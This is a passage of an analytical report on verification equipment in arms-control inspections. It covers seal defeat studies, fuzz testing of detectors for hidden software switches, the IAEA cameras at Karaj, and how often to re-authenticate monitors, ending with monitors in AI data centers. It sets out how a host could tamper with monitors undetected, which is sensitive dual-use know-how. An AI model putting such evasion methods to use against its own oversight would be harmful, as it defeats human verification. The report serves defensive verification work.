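| Vibration on a loaded drum | Two of six adhesive seals of one type | None reported |

Weather did little harm, but rough handling did much more, and ten of the 70 ordinary cup seals had failed by the end. The engineers traced the drop-test failures to one type of metal sleeve that held the wire, so a better sleeve would probably have prevented them.

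The marks on the seals that passed are more troublesome for inspectors. After these tests, an examiner in Vienna who felt the cup seals for anything odd would have found stretched holes on nearly every one, though nobody had tampered with them. Tanner and colleagues scored each seal only as a pass or a fail, and didn't have anyone try to tell wear from tampering.

The three failed Cobras all looked sound after the pull test, and the engineers at first recorded them as passes. They noticed that the cable had slipped very slightly only when they compared photographs from before and after. The cause was innocent. The tool for closing the seals had broken during preparation and left some of them only partly closed. Inspectors who found such a slip in a host's storeroom would have had to decide what it meant without knowing about the tool.

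Marks from ordinary wear can far outnumber marks from tampering. Suppose inspectors check 200 seals, one of which the host has opened. Wear has marked 10 percent of the other 199, and the inspectors have an 80 percent chance of noticing the real intrusion. They can expect to find about 20 marks from wear and 0.8 from tampering, so any given marked seal has only about a 4 percent chance of being the one the host opened. Inspectors who protest about every mark will make about 20 false accusations, but if they start dismissing marks as wear, they will probably dismiss the real one too.

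START made this problem easier to manage by letting inspectors who found marks on a container switch to another detector set without having to prove that the host had made the marks. A false alarm meant losing only a spare detector or a few hours, so they could be strict. Without a spare, inspectors must choose for each doubtful mark whether to trust the device or accuse the host.

Tanner and colleagues recommended Cobra seals for monitoring equipment stored between inspections, and adhesive seals only for short periods, such as a lunch break, or for less sensitive items. They cited a precedent from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors stored equipment at a point of entry in Russia using shrink wrap, Cobra seals and adhesive seals together.

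They also found that a good seal can be useless if it doesn't suit the opening. The covers over Mayak's storage tubes were to carry seals, but none of the loop seals worked on the full-size model the engineers built. The Cobra didn't fit, and with the others someone could quite possibly have lifted the cover without disturbing the seal. PNNL proposed a small change to the cover, but the engineers understood that this was impossible because of its effect on the construction budget and schedule.

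### Three replies to the seal results

People who rely on seals can point out that nobody uses them alone. In *Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development*, Weeks, Phillips and colleagues describe custody arrangements for dismantling warheads that use every available means of detecting cheating, including cameras where sealed items are stored. Their seal reader photographs a seal under light from several directions, and software then switches back and forth between the old and new images so that small differences seem to blink. They used it on 49 seals in a field exercise.

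This reply works only if another layer would catch the alteration that the seal missed. With START's stored detectors, the next layer was often the operability check, which cannot find a hidden switch. Cameras can add protection, but in 2003 Johnston and Maerli considered the problem of protecting them from tampering in a host's building largely unsolved. The IAEA's current camera, introduced since then, has its critical parts in a sealed core.

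Another reply is that the Los Alamos and Argonne results mostly concern cheap commercial seals and careless inspection. The point about inspection is well founded. The team's definition of defeat depends on the inspection protocol, and most of the attacks had simple countermeasures. Thibodeau's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices* quotes a specialist who says that people can find tampering if they look for it but usually give a seal "a once-over". The Cobra photographs at PNNL also support this point.

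The point about cheapness is much weaker, because the sample included government designs and seals in nuclear use, and price barely affected the result. Thibodeau also quotes Michaud, who helped the Argonne team train IAEA inspectors, as saying that containers for treaty-verification equipment carry the same types of seal as commercial goods. This is one trainer's account in the trade press, but it agrees with the recommendations for Mayak, which listed only commercial seals.

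The last reply is that inspectors need to catch a state only once. If each covert opening has a 90 percent chance of leaving no trace, a host that makes ten openings has only a 35 percent chance of leaving no trace in any of them. This is a good argument where cheating requires many openings, as it did when START's inspectors chose among three containers. But a host that wants to fit one device with a hidden switch may need only one opening, which it can carry out when it chooses, after practicing on copies. Michaud says that when he asked one manufacturer for a sample, it sent him a stack of genuine seals.

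The 90 percent in that calculation is invented, because no published study measures how often a skilled attempt gets past an alert inspector with good photographs. If the true figure is 99 percent, the host has a 90 percent chance of making all ten openings unnoticed. If it is 50 percent, the chance is about one in a thousand. So the argument about repetition could justify great confidence in seals or almost none.

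### The enclosures that nobody has reported on

Johnston's team attributed the weakness of ordinary seals to the fact that evidence of an opening stays on the seal, in the host's hands, until an inspector arrives. This gives the host time to remove the evidence or substitute a fresh seal. The team proposed that seals should instead hold a secret that any opening erases, as TRACE and Sandia's sensor node do, and built a working electronic prototype from less than $8 of parts.

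Enclosures of that kind don't leave the evidence in the host's hands, so the results for 244 seals don't necessarily apply to them. But a device built on this principle can still be flawed. Johnston and Warner list unsolved problems with their own prototypes, including battery life, false alarms and intruders who get past the sensors unnoticed.

Most assessments of the strongest enclosures are not public. Smartt and Gastelum note that researchers have studied seals more than enclosures, and that newer technologies could help adversaries attack both. The PNNL report on Mayak leaves out the vulnerability assessment that Los Alamos carried out in parallel. Weeks and colleagues describe their seal reader in detail but withhold the results of the exercise where they used it.

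There is a sensible reason for the secrecy, since a published attack would be easier to copy. But secrecy protects less against a host than against a thief. A host that must certify an enclosure before allowing it into a sensitive building will want to examine it closely, and can then run its own tests and keep the results secret. An inspecting state that didn't build the enclosure, or a small member of an international agreement, may know less about its weaknesses than the host does, unless it has its own laboratory to attack a copy.

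## Can a device be trusted again after a gap in custody?

Inspectors who can't be sure that an enclosure kept the host out can still test the device inside it. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assume the worst case, in which the host can get past most seals, locks and passwords undetected and so has full access to the hardware and software. If inspectors could test a device well enough to trust it again after that, a gap in custody would only delay them.

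Good tests can restore much of the trust in a simple instrument, but less in a device that runs software. No test can supply the readings that a device failed to take, or that the host withheld, while the device was out of the inspectors' reach.

### What a calibration test misses

In Vavrek and colleagues' main example, the two sides have agreed to measure a warhead on a Friday between 2 and 3 pm. While the host has the detector for certification, it adds code that duplicates one in ten of the gamma rays the detector counts, but only during that hour. It then presents a weapon with 10 percent of its fissile material removed. The weapon gives off 90 percent of the expected gamma rays, and the code adds a tenth of that, for a total of 99 percent, which looks normal. After ten such weapons, the host would secretly have a whole weapon's worth of material.

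An operability check on Friday morning would find nothing wrong, even with a stronger source or a longer count, because the detector works properly at that hour. Vavrek and colleagues liken such alterations to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

A host that wants only a small bias may not need a hidden switch, because a neutron detector that had lost an eighth of its sensitivity would still have passed the START check.

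Checking the software against a trusted copy is a better test, but the check has to cover everything the device runs. In their demonstration, Vavrek and colleagues replaced functions in an open-source library that the detector's control program used to copy and save data. They did not change the program itself, so inspectors who checked only the program would have found it unchanged.

### Comparing a detector with its own past

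Fuzz testing began in the late 1980s as a simple way to find software bugs. Programmers feed a program random input and see whether it crashes. In differential testing, they run two versions of a program on the same input and look for differences. Vavrek and colleagues combined the two and applied them to a physical instrument:

1. Before the detector leaves home, the inspectors run it many times with random settings, some of them unusual, and record the results. They keep the settings secret.
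2. The host takes the detector for certification and may alter it.
3. Both sides make the treaty measurement.
4. The host returns the detector.
5. The inspectors run the same settings again and compare the two sets of results.

A hidden switch needs a trigger, and testing the device with random settings may set it off by chance. Inspectors can also vary the detector's clock, in case the switch responds to a particular time, such as Friday afternoon. They might also repeat the sequence before the treaty measurement, because altered code could delete itself once the measurement is done.

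The team tried this on a gamma-ray detector with a sodium iodide crystal about 10 centimetres on each side, similar to one that the United States has used to measure nuclear weapons. The crystal flashes when a gamma ray hits it, and a light-sensitive tube turns the flash into an electrical pulse. The electronics sort the pulses by size into 1,024 channels, and the counts in all the channels make up a spectrum. Each test consisted of 100 spectra of a small caesium-137 source, and in the timed test each spectrum took 30 seconds.

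Radioactive decay is random, so two spectra never match exactly, even from a sound detector. The team measured the difference with

D = (1/J) × Σ (x − y)² / (x + y)

where x and y are the counts in the same channel of the two spectra, J is the number of channels, and the sum covers all of them. If only chance separates the spectra, D should be about 1. Suppose, for example, that a channel averages 400 counts. Chance alone makes two readings differ by about 28, and 28² / 800 is about 1. If altered code raised the second reading to 600, the same term would be 200² / 1,000, or 40.

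The team tried two alterations, and a later experiment added a third.

| | Timed alteration | Count-based alteration | Sunday alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Duplicated 10 percent of counts between 2 and 3 pm | Added or dropped counts to bring the total close to an expected 9,580 | Duplicated half of the counts on Sundays |
| Compared with | The same detector's earlier results | The same detector's earlier results | Another detector |
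| Alarm level for D | 2 | 4 | None; the researchers judged by eye |
| Without the alteration | All 100 results below 2 | Nearly all below 4 | Mostly between about 3 and 15 |
| With the alteration | 38 of 100 above 2 | 70 of 100 above 4 | Altered results clearly above the rest |

The timed alteration showed up because the inspectors had set the clock at random between 1 and 4 pm, so about a third of the measurements fell in the host's chosen hour. The count-based code was meant to disguise a weapon with an unusual count, but random settings also produced unusual counts, and the code altered those too.

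These alterations were fairly easy to catch because the inspectors varied the condition that triggered them. The clock test depends on how narrow the host's window is and how well the inspectors can guess it. If the code is active for one hour a week and the inspectors choose times at random from the whole week, each measurement has a 1 in 168 chance of falling in that hour. A hundred measurements would have only about a 45 percent chance of including at least one hit. Raising that to 95 percent would take 502 measurements, or just over four hours at 30 seconds each, which is longer than START's whole limit for choosing and checking a detector.

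A host could also make its code stay inactive during any measurement with unusual settings, since the treaty measurement would use agreed ones. Inspectors could counter this by including many runs at the agreed settings and changing only the clock. But they can't vary every possible trigger. Vavrek and colleagues point out that code could stay inactive until it detected the gamma rays of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium-137 would never set it off. Testing with uranium and plutonium sources would solve this problem, but they are much harder for an inspection team to bring and use.

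A more ordinary problem is temperature, which changes how strongly the tube amplifies each flash and so stretches or squeezes the spectrum. The team limited this effect by running both sequences in the same place within a few hours, but a detector in a host's storeroom may wait months between them. Even with the short gap, the count-based test needed a higher alarm level, and the first result from the unaltered detector still set off a false alarm, perhaps because the equipment had just started up.

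Fuzz testing is least suited to some of the most sensitive instruments. An information barrier may reduce a measurement to between one and six bits, such as a pass or a fail, which gives inspectors almost nothing to compare. Designers also give some warhead-measuring systems few adjustable settings for security. Vavrek and colleagues present fuzz testing as one of many tools for making cheating difficult or expensive.

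### Comparing a detector with a trusted copy

If the inspectors replay a fixed list of settings, altered software could record the list the first time they use it on the host's territory and switch itself off whenever those settings recur. The inspectors can't just make a new list, because they have no results for it from before the detector left home.

Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, propose comparing the suspect detector with one that has never left the inspectors' laboratory. Inspectors can then invent new tests at any time, for instance after someone thinks of a new attack, and can test detectors that went abroad before anyone recorded a baseline. The idea grew out of discussions with staff of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose inspectors carried out New START inspections.

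The difficulty is that two properly working detectors don't give the same results. Li and colleagues used three sodium iodide detectors of the same size. Harshaw made two, one dating from 1985 or earlier and the other from 1998 or earlier, and Bicron made the third, which is of unknown age. Their resolution, which is how sharply a detector separates gamma rays of similar energy, ranged from 3.42 percent for the best to 4.33 percent for the worst.

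The researchers first calibrated each detector with europium-154, which gives off gamma rays of several known energies. Then they ran the same 100 random settings on all three, with and without the Sunday alteration. They set the clock to random times in the preceding week, so about one measurement in seven fell on a Sunday.

When they compared one detector with its own earlier results, D was about 0.6 and the Sunday measurements stood out at once. When they compared different detectors, innocent differences alone mostly gave D values from 3 to 15, so no single alarm level would work. But when they plotted D against the pulse width, one of the settings they had varied, the innocent results fell along a curve and the Sunday results sat a fairly constant distance above it. This worked for every pair they tested, including pairs from different manufacturers, whether the trusted detector had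 better or worse resolution than the suspect one.

That is encouraging for old equipment, but the alteration was large. Duplicating half the counts raises the total by 50 percent, which would hide the removal of a third of a source. (Li and colleagues say half, but duplicating half the counts from half a source gives only three quarters of the original total.) The earlier timed alteration duplicated a fifth as many counts, and an effect that small might be indistinguishable from the innocent differences. Li and colleagues list smaller alterations as future work.

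The Sunday results were also noticeable partly because the same detector gave correct results on the other six days. A permanent alteration would have shifted every point, and the inspectors might have put the shift down to normal differences between two units. In that case, the detector's own earlier results are a better comparison, if the inspectors have them.

An alarm shows only that the detector has changed. Li and colleagues haven't tested damaged detectors, so they don't know how often a knock in transit would look like tampering. They also saw the start-up effect again, and it was similar in size to the alteration. Inspectors could repeat a suspicious measurement at the same settings, since a start-up fault would probably go away and a hidden switch would probably respond again.

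The trusted copy has to stay trusted too. If the inspectors take it to the inspection site to save time, or leave it there between visits, it also has a gap in custody. If they keep it at home, the two detectors work at different temperatures and against different background radiation, which can cause false alarms.

### When the host examines the device

Vavrek and colleagues call certification "a prime opportunity for tampering by the host", because the host may need to open the device, perhaps without the inspectors present. In June 2022, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States held a demonstration at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear site in Tennessee with real security rules. The demonstration examined how certification affects the inspectors' trust in the device and its data.

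*2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes the demonstration's aim as using inspector-supplied equipment inside a host's facility while meeting the host's certification needs. One of the three non-American partners supplied Y-12 with the device, the wired version of Sandia's Chain of Custody Item Monitor, the sensor node that signs its own data.

The American host was examining a device that an American laboratory had designed, so it had less to fear from unfamiliar electronics than most hosts would. But the foreign inspectors were relying on a design from the host's country. In a treaty between rivals, inspectors would probably want to study the design and build their own copies before they trusted it.

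The order of the checks matters for a node like this. Its enclosure destroys the signing key if someone breaks in, so if the host opens the node for certification after the inspectors have installed their key, it will either destroy the key or have to defeat the enclosure. If the host opens the node first, the key is safe, but the inspectors must install it in hardware that the host has handled. The host could instead open a sample and leave the working node closed, which protects the inspectors better but requires the host to trust that the sample matches the working node.

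How much certification reduces the inspectors' confidence therefore depends on whether they are present, which unit the host opens, and what they may test afterwards. Friendly governments can learn a lot about these practical details from an exercise, but less about whether a determined host would get an alteration past the inspectors. Vavrek and colleagues plan to fuzz test the software of the same type of node, which could give inspectors a check to run after certification.

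### The cameras at Karaj

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), Iran agreed to keep the IAEA's monitoring equipment running but to hand over the data at a later, unspecified date. This agreement ended on 24 June.

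That same month, an apparent sabotage attack damaged a workshop at the TESA Karaj complex, northwest of Tehran, that made parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges. The attack destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there, and Iran then removed them all (Euronews, 2021).

Inspectors saw the cameras again on 4 September. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that one was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing. An unnamed Iranian official later said that the attack had destroyed the data storage too (Tasnim, *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*). That could be true, but the IAEA had no way to check it.

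On 12 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation. Inspectors did this at all the necessary sites between 20 and 22 September, except the Karaj workshop, where Iran refused them access (IAEA, 2021). The joint seals protected the recordings from secret changes by either side, but did not let the agency view them.

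In a letter of 16 September, the IAEA (2021) said it was essential to install new cameras before the workshop produced any more rotor tubes and bellows, two of the main moving parts of a centrifuge. The agency was right to insist, because a camera installed after production resumed could not show how many parts the workshop had already made.

Iran replied in October that it had no legal obligation to allow the replacement, and that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the suggestion and offered to let Iran inspect the cameras with agency officials present, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. START had dealt with the same fear by letting the host examine newly arrived detectors in front of the inspectors, but that rule was in place before any dispute began. The IAEA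 made its offer after five months of argument.

Iran agreed in December to let the agency reinstall cameras. On 19 January 2022, it told the agency that it would make the parts in Esfahan instead and that the agency could adjust its monitoring to match, Sawt Beirut International reports.

The IAEA could resume monitoring by bringing its own cameras. It could not recover the destroyed camera's footage, and it had no footage from the workshop for at least five months after Iran removed the cameras. In November 2021 the agency could not verify whether production had resumed. Without a count of the rotor tubes made during the gap, inspectors would find it hard to rule out an undeclared stock of centrifuges later.

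The two cameras that looked intact had been in Iran's custody for more than two months. The agency could have tested them, but even if they had passed every test, the gap in the recordings would have remained, and the agency had new cameras available.

### IAEA equipment in Iran since June 2025

The present gap is longer and covers more sites. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants in a 12-day campaign. By mid-November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Attacks hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

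Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr plant in September. At the bombed sites, however, they have been unable to examine any surviving cameras or seals for 17 months. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it cannot proceed with discussions on monitoring while under threat of attack, but also reaffirmed its commitment to resume its safeguards obligations.

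Any equipment that remains will be hard to interpret, because an explosion can break a seal just as a host can, and a power cut can stop a camera. An IAEA electronic seal that had fresh main batteries in June 2025 could run on them until about mid-2027, so a few seals might still hold a useful record if they are undamaged. An intact seal on a container of uranium would be very valuable because it would be evidence about the whole period, but inspectors could learn almost nothing from a broken seal about who broke it.

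The agency can't use new equipment to find out where the uranium went during the gap. Its last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched up to 60 percent was 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. To produce a current figure, inspectors would have to find and measure the material again. That would give them a new baseline, but they could only partly reconstruct what happened in between.

### Recovery plans and replacement

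The IAEA cases show why engineers should decide in advance what to do after a gap in custody. Tolk and colleagues, who require a recovery plan for every safeguards system, warn that equipment designed without security in mind is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make more secure later. If engineers write the recovery plan after the gap, they may therefore need a test that the device was not built to allow.

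A useful plan would start with the last time the inspectors knew the device was sound, since every unsigned reading after that is in doubt. Signed records may still be reliable if the key stayed secure, and copies that had already reached the inspectors are safer than those still in the host's building. The plan should also specify the tests the device must pass to return to service, the source of a spare, and a deadline for the host to certify it. Inspectors need other evidence for the missing period, such as a fresh count of the material or the operator's production records.

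The old device should stay under both sides' seals until somebody has examined it. Otherwise a quick replacement could destroy the best evidence of what happened. The parties should probably agree on this beforehand, because at Karaj, Iran removed the cameras itself and the agency did not see them for about two months.

Testing is enough when the gap was short, the enclosure looks intact and the device is simple. It can also be enough for some devices with damaged enclosures, if inspectors can open them and compare every part that matters with a trusted copy. A memory chip that can be programmed only once is a good candidate for this comparison. Fuzz testing adds confidence in such cases and may catch an alteration that the other checks missed.

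If the host may have copied a secret key, the inspectors' only sound option is to replace the device. Copying the key does not change how the device works, so no test of its behaviour can reveal the copying. Putting a new key into the old device would help only if the inspectors were sure that nobody had altered the hardware.

The same is true of a device that runs complex software, if the host had enough time alone with it to change it and the inspectors can't read out everything inside. To find a hidden switch by testing, they would have to guess its trigger, and some triggers, such as plutonium or the device's location, are hard to reproduce. Skilled examiners might clear the device in their own laboratory given months, but by then the inspectors would need another one in the field.

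A replacement must also come from outside the host's reach, like the spare sets that START's teams brought with them. Even a good spare needs the host's certification, which creates another gap in custody unless the inspectors can watch the certification or sample the result.

If the host refuses both a proper examination and a replacement, inspectors shouldn't treat a passed calibration test as a substitute. They should report that they can't verify what the device was meant to measure, as the IAEA did about Karaj in November 2021.

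## How often must equipment be re-authenticated?

Inspectors also have to decide when to test or replace a device that shows no sign of trouble. Neither START nor New START set a deadline for re-authenticating a stored detector, and the IAEA does not appear to publish one for the cameras and monitors it leaves in other countries. Most of the intervals in treaties and manuals are for other things, such as battery life or the timing of inspectors' visits.

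### Intervals in use

| Equipment | Interval | What the interval means |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron detector supplied by the inspectors (START and New START) | Every inspection | Operability check with a neutron source |
| Neutron detector supplied by the host (New START) | Every inspection | Check against background radiation only |
| The same detector | At most once every two years | Check with a neutron source |
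| IAEA cup seal | Every time inspectors remove it | Examination in Vienna |
| IAEA unattended system | About 90 days | Time between inspectors' visits |
| IAEA adhesive seal | 24 hours or less | Longest intended use |
| IAEA multi-camera server | About 48 hours | Backup power |
| IAEA portable camera | Up to 100 days | Battery life |
| IAEA electronic seal | Two years | Main battery life |
| IAEA ultrasonic bolt seal, used mostly underwater | Decades | Physical durability |

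New START's two-year figure limited how often inspectors could ask for a source test. It was not a re-authentication schedule, because the treaty did not require them to repeat the test. According to the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the test's purpose was to confirm that the detector's characteristics were stable, so it was meant to detect ageing, not tampering.

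How often the IAEA checks its equipment depends mostly on how often its inspectors visit. According to the IAEA, inspectors replace cup seals during inspections, so each seal stays in place between visits. The IAEA's equipment manual reports that in 2009 the agency removed and verified about 19,700 seals and checked another 8,500 in place. It made 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, an average of one every 95 days at each. That is close to the 90 days that Haddal and colleagues give as the usual time between visits to unattended systems, but the interval varies widely between facilities.

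Checking seals is not a full re-authentication. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that inspectors may need to re-authenticate a device before each use if they use it only occasionally. For a device in continuous use, they give no interval and ask only that re-authentication not hinder operations. Geelhood and colleagues want inspectors to verify a system's state before each use. For equipment that the IAEA shares with a plant operator, Tolk and Zendel's *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009) leaves calibration and routine maintenance to each agreement.

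Proposals for AI are no more specific. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adopts a US government control under which an organisation inspects components for tampering at random, at a frequency it chooses, or when something suggests a need. The standard also says the organisation should examine critical hardware before first use and "periodically thereafter", with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors routinely check a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices in data centers, but gives no interval.

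### What a clean seal shows

Suppose inspectors return to a storeroom and find no sign of tampering on a device's seal. How much this should reassure them depends on how often their inspection would catch a seal that had been opened, and nobody has published that figure for seals opened by a skilled host. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the host has altered 100 of 1,000 stored devices, or 10 percent. If the seal inspection catches 80 percent of alterations, it passes 20 altered devices. If it also raises a false alarm for 2 percent of the 900 sound devices, it flags 18 and passes 882. Of the 902 devices that pass, 20 are altered, so a clean result cuts the chance of alteration from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent.

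An inspection that catches only 20 percent of the alterations passes 80 altered devices along with the 882 sound ones. A device with a clean seal then has an 80 in 962 chance of being altered, or about 8.3 percent, so the inspectors have learned very little.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results:

P = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

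Here P is the chance that a device with a clean seal is altered, p is that chance before the inspection, d is the share of alterations that the inspection catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. If d is no higher than f, a clean result gives no reassurance. A host brings d down to f if it can close a seal so well that it looks no worse than an untouched one.

A government's initial suspicion matters as much as the quality of the inspection. After a clean result from the better inspection, a suspicion of 50 percent would fall to 17 percent, and a suspicion of 1 percent would fall to 0.2 percent. Two governments could therefore agree that the same seal was clean and still disagree about whether to use the device.

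A mark on the seal is more informative than a clean result. With the better inspection, 80 of the 98 devices that raise an alarm (82 percent) are altered, compared with 53 percent for the weaker one. These percentages depend on the low false-alarm rate and would fall sharply in a storeroom where ordinary wear marks one seal in ten.

### Risk over several storage periods

Inspectors who use the device after a clean result and then put it back in storage carry the remaining risk into the next period. If the host has a new 10 percent chance of altering the device each time, the chance that it is still sound after n clean inspections is (1 − P)ⁿ. With the same invented numbers, the chance that the host has altered it is:

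| Storage periods, all with clean seals | Inspection catches 80 percent | Inspection catches 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 20.1% | 58.0% |

Inspectors could use a table like this to decide when a device should be sent back for a full laboratory examination. If they would accept a risk of up to 10 percent, the better inspection allows four storage periods and the weaker one allows only one. A laboratory examination that found every alteration would bring the risk back to zero. So would replacing the device, if the host had never had access to the replacement.

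The calculation assumes that the host's decision in one period does not depend on what it did before, and that the inspection's chance of catching an opening does not depend on earlier results. Neither assumption is very realistic. A host that has found a way past the seal can use it again, so the inspection may be likely to miss every opening if it missed the first.

The inspectors may also be unsure what kind of host they are dealing with. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the host alters the device in the first storage period, and a 90 percent chance that it never does. The risk after one clean inspection is again 2.2 percent, but it doesn't grow afterwards, because the host has no further decision to make. After five periods the risk could therefore be 2.2 percent if the inspectors think the host decides only once, or 10.6 percent if they think the danger recurs in each period.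 A change of government or rising stakes would be reasons to think that it recurs.

### Why a fixed expiry date misleads

An expiry date suits a battery because it runs down at a fairly steady rate, but a host can choose when to alter a device. If inspectors examine a camera every 24 months on a known date, the host can alter it the day after they leave and use the altered camera for almost 24 months. An alteration made at a random time would last 12 months on average before the next inspection, so inspectors who planned around that average would underestimate the exposure by half.

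A successful alteration to a camera lasts until someone finds it, and routine visits may not reveal it. If inspectors put a new seal on the camera at each visit, they are protecting an altered camera, even if every later seal is intact and honestly reported.

Knowing the date also helps the host prepare for the examination. The host could set altered code to delete itself the day before. A physical alteration is harder to undo because the host would have to open the enclosure again, and each opening might leave a trace.

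Shortening the interval between re-authentications helps less than it seems to if the host can alter the equipment in one night. Quarterly visits instead of annual ones still leave the host four undisturbed periods a year, each long enough to make the alteration. More frequent visits do let inspectors find an alteration sooner, provided that their examination can detect it at all.

### The attacker's time or random visits

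The IAEA already bases the frequency of some of its inspections on conversion time, the time a cheat would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates this time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

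These estimates are deliberately short. They assume the state already has all the necessary plants, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon. According to IAEA guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency may accept a longer time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material.

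Inspectors could set re-authentication intervals in the same way, but they would have to decide which of the attacker's activities to time. Altering a device is a poor choice because it takes too little time for any inspection schedule to interrupt it. Ordinary seals have taken minutes or less to defeat, and a state can do most of the work in advance. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary that knows everything about the system except its passwords and keys, and can make exact counterfeits of any enclosure it damages.

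How often inspectors must re-authenticate a device depends on how long the host needs the altered device to keep giving false readings before it gains anything. For a camera that watches used reactor fuel, this includes the month or more that the host would need to extract plutonium and shape it. Inspectors who examined the camera every month would find the alteration at about the time the host could first finish. A 90-day interval would be at the far end of the estimate. With the neutron detector, a single false reading could be all the host wants, so a fixed schedule would not help and inspectors have to check the detector before every use.

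For a camera that watches plutonium metal, the same reasoning would call for an examination about once a week, which is hardly practical. The IAEA partly addresses this by having the equipment report on its own condition. According to the glossary, regular reports make it possible to detect a failure or tampering early enough to act. But a device with altered software and an intact key can keep reporting that nothing is wrong, so the reports shorten the delay only for intrusions that the enclosure detects.

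Random visits rely on unpredictable timing rather than on outpacing the host. To compare them with visits on fixed dates, suppose that the host needs three months of false readings and starts the day after a visit, and that an examination at the end of any of those months will find the alteration. A monthly draw decides whether a random visit takes place, with the odds set to give the same average number of visits as the fixed dates. The numbers are again invented.

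| Average time between examinations | Chance of discovery, fixed dates | Chance of discovery, random visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 70% |
| 4 months | 0% | 58% |
| 6 months | 0% | 42% |
| 12 months | 0% | 23% |
| 24 months | 0% | 12% |

Fixed dates are better if the inspectors know how long the host needs to alter the equipment and can visit at least that often. In every other case in the table, random visits are better, because a host who knows the dates can finish before the next visit. The advantage is modest when visits are infrequent, though. A 12 percent chance of discovery might not deter a determined host, and an alteration could last indefinitely if the random dates keep missing it.

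Inspectors' uncertainty about how much time the host needs is another reason to make some visits random. If they think the host needs three months but it can manage with two, the chance of discovery under a fixed three-month schedule falls from 100 percent to zero, while random visits at the same average rate would still give a 56 percent chance. A sensible compromise is a fixed maximum interval with extra random visits in between.

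The random draw has to be repeated every month. If the inspectors promise one random visit per calendar year and come in March, the host knows there won't be another until January. The visit also has to surprise the host. Under START, a team gave at least 16 hours' notice before it landed, which may be long enough to restore a device to its original state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections of data centers and similar sites, whether periodic or by surprise, take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

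### Events that end validity at once

After some events, inspectors should treat a device's readings as unverified until they have re-authenticated or replaced it, regardless of the schedule. These events remove the reason for believing that nobody has altered the device, although they don't show that the host has cheated.

A broken seal is the clearest reason to re-authenticate equipment. IAEA rules normally require that the agency be told by the fastest available means if a seal or camera has been compromised or may have to be, even if a seal was broken by accident or in an emergency. Prompt notice helps an honest host because it shortens the period in doubt. A cut wire or a hole in the container wall also invalidates the earlier authentication, even if the seal itself is intact.

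An enclosure that relies on sensors is no longer valid once it loses power, because an intruder could have come and gone while the sensors were off. A dead main battery in the IAEA's electronic seal is less serious because the emergency battery still protects the keys, but the seal would presumably have stopped collecting evidence about the sealed item. Even a power failure that looks innocent may have given the host a chance to tamper.

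A repair or upgrade invalidates the earlier authentication of at least the parts it touches. Haddal and colleagues advise a new vulnerability review after any modification and before the equipment goes into use, because changes made after a review can introduce new risks. The US control behind the SL5 standard lists a change in a component's packaging, specifications, factory or supplier as a sign that it may need inspection, so a spare part from a new factory should need its own approval.

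A missing record is harder to judge because networks drop messages and people lose paperwork. Inspectors could agree in advance to ignore very short interruptions, but a published tolerance of ten minutes would let the host create a ten-minute gap whenever it wanted. A safer rule is to ignore only gaps too short for any known attack, and to count how often they occur. If the missing item might include a secret key, there should be no tolerance. According to the glossary, the agency cannot authenticate information from equipment with a compromised security-critical component, or use that information to draw conclusions.

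A newly published attack can invalidate the authentication of every device of the same type on the same day, even if nobody has touched them. It also makes past inspections weaker evidence that equipment was not altered. Suppose inspectors believed their seal check caught 80 percent of alterations, and a researcher then shows a method that cuts this to 20 percent. In the earlier example, the estimated chance of alteration after five clean storage periods would rise from 10.6 to 35.2 percent. Inspectors should revise their estimates back to the time when a state could plausibly have discovered the method itself, which may be years before publication.

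## Devices that stay in a host's data center

A network monitor in a host's data center runs continuously, so inspectors have no idle period in which to test it before relying on it, as they do with a stored neutron detector. It also stays in the building until they replace it, so a new gap in custody begins each time they leave the site.

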